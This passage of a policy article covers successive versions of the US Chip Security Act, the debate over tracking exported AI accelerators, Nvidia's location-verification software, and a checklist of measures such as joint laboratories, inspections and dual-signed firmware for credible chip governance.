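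In June, the bill's House sponsor offered a detailed version for the defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. Periodic audits at the customer's site or attestations by a trustworthy company would qualify, so the mechanism need not be in the chip.

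The requirements for these mechanisms include no clause on certification or laboratory testing, so a vendor would not need a FIPS 140 or Common Criteria certificate. The nearest provision requires the Commerce Department to assess, within two years and then annually for three more, how easily someone could tamper with each method studied and the expected cost of doing so "at-scale". That cost is close to the effort per chip, which is not given on any certificate. But the department would make the estimate itself and would not have to test hardware.

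Successive versions of the bill have weakened the duty to report tampering. The original Senate bill, on the U.S. Congress website, required licence holders to report credible information about tampering. The committee's text of March 2026, quoted by Rehman, required the department to include a reporting duty in its final rule. Under the June text, the rule "may include" one. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also notes that the department's deadline for requiring mechanisms grew from 180 days to a year.

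The June text offers foreign buyers limited reassurance. It says that nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. But it doesn't forbid manufacturers from building such functions, and it gives foreign governments no way to find out whether a chip contains them. The department must consider whether enhanced mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities, but its report goes to Congress and may have a classified annex.

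Opponents have focused on security and feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that the bill would create new vulnerabilities in American chips. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though not in writing. In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

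The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the bill's cost to the Commerce Department at $12 million up to 2031, enough for ten employees to write the regulations, process licences and prepare reports. The estimate includes no laboratory programme.

Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on 30 November that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that a new compliance chief will report to the chief executive and the board. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates the location is accurate to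 about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, or Hong Kong from Shenzhen.

A regulator would want to know whether an owner could feed the Fleet Intelligence monitoring software false locations, and a foreign customer would want to know what else it reports to an American company that may share the results with US auditors. A certificate for the security module inside the chip would not cover either concern, because the software is a separate product.

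### A checklist for a credible scheme

Some of the following measures come from published proposals, and others are inferences from the cases above.

- Joint laboratories, in which evaluators from the exporting and the buying country examine the same design. This is an inference from the Huawei centre, with the difference that neither government would have sole control. The vendor would have to show its most valuable secrets to a foreign state, which American export rules might prevent. Evaluators could also keep quiet about a flaw and pass it to their own intelligence services, so each side would need its own copy of the test results.

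- Random sampling with destructive inspection. Rehman proposes random or short-notice visits to data centres, because an owner with advance warning can move incriminating equipment. CNAS proposes inspections that look for signs of tampering. Taking delivered chips apart to look for undeclared functions is an inference. It costs the buyer the chips, and nobody has published a test of the method on circuits as fine as those of current accelerators.

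- Published designs and attack ratings. Petrie and colleagues want a separate security processor partly because outsiders could audit it, and the ROCA researchers blamed secrecy for that flaw's long life. Publishing the score for each phase of the easiest known attack is an inference. It would let a regulator see the effort per chip, while a foreign buyer could at least study the part that enforces the rules. Publication would also help attackers and could lower the chip's score. A design that falls below its grade when its documents become public was relying on a secret that a determined state could probably buy or steal.

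- Paid outside attackers. CNAS proposes hired teams and public prizes. The cost is small beside the price of a fleet of accelerators, but an owner or a foreign intelligence service may pay more than the prize for a working attack. Attackers may also find flaws in hardware that nobody can patch, so the scheme needs a rule in advance about what happens to chips already sold.

- Firmware updates that need two signatures, one from the manufacturer and one from a body that the buyer trusts. This is an inference from the Juniper case. It would stop the manufacturer from adding a function alone, but it would slow urgent patches, and the buyer's body could refuse an update that closed a way round the governance feature. A time limit on refusals, with a joint laboratory to settle disputes, would reduce that risk without removing it.

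- Expiry dates tied to fresh attacks. Neither FIPS 140 nor EUCC makes a laboratory attack an unchanged product again during a certificate's normal five years. A shorter period, perhaps two years, with compulsory new attack testing before renewal, is an inference. The tests would cost the vendor money for chips it no longer sells. Expiry also does nothing to chips already in a data centre unless the regulator links it to something the owner needs, such as permission to buy more chips or to go longer without an inspection.
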